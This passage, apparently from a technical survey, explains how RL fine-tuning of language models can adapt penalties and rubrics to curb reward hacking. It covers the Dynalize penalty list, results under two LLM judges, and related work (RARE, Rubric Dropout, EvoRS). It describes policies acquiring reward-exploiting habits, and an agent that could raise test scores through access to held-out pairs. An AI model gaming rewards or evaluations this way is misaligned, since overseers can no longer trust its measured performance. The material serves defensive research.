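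Baldo and colleagues show why a second, independent judge is useful. In their counselling experiment, GLM 5.2, the language model that graded the benchmark, had also helped to shape the reward, so they repeated the grading with Kimi-K3, a model from another developer. With GLM 5.2 as the judge, the final score was 3.37 without their method and 3.80 with it. With Kimi-K3, the scores were 3.54 and 4.06, so the benefit did not depend on GLM 5.2 doing the grading.

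### Penalties that change with the policy

Under Dynalize, the method by which Baldo and colleagues penalise emerging habits, the reward at training step t is

r(x, y) − λ · (number of active penalties that the response triggers)

with λ = 0.5. The list of penalties changes as follows:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits among those that scored above their group's average.
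2. It may propose one new penalty, described in words, if it finds the habit in responses to at least two different prompts.
3. A second check rejects the proposal if an existing penalty already covers the habit.
4. A smaller language model checks every new response against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

In story writing, the final benchmark score was 60.5 with the method and 54.8 without it. The best score at any point was also higher with the method, at 62.1 compared with 58.9, so the method did more than prevent the late decline. In counselling, the method found 20 habits over the whole run. By the end, the policy trained without penalties averaged more than four of these habits per reply, while the policy trained with penalties averaged fewer than two. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted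 at a low rate.

These penalties make the reward less smooth by design. If the reward model's score changes by at most L per word edit and one edit can trigger up to k penalties, the combined reward can change by as much as L + 0.5k. The developer should therefore run the distance tests on the combined reward as well as on the reward model alone.

The penalties also address a problem that no distance between two responses can express. Adding "Okay" to the start of one reply is harmless, so it shouldn't change the reply's score. But if a policy opens 60% of its replies that way, the policy as a whole has a fault, which someone can see only by comparing many responses.

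The method can react to a habit only after the policy has begun to show it, and checking every response adds computation to training. The researchers also tested it on only one task at a time.

Other work from 2026 changes the criteria in a rubric, a written list of requirements that a language model checks. *RARE* replaces only saturated criteria, which no longer separate the policy's responses. By the variance formula, a criterion that every response meets adds nothing to the variance, so the policy can't learn from it. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on any one criterion.

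Li, Chen and colleagues (*EvoRS*, 2026) go further and let an agent revise the whole reward system, including how it calculates and combines scores. In writing and roleplay, they found that even a comprehensive reward system became unreliable if it stayed fixed throughout training. A developer who lets an agent revise the reward this freely should not give it access to the held-out pairs or the final judge, because the agent could then improve the test results without improving the reward.
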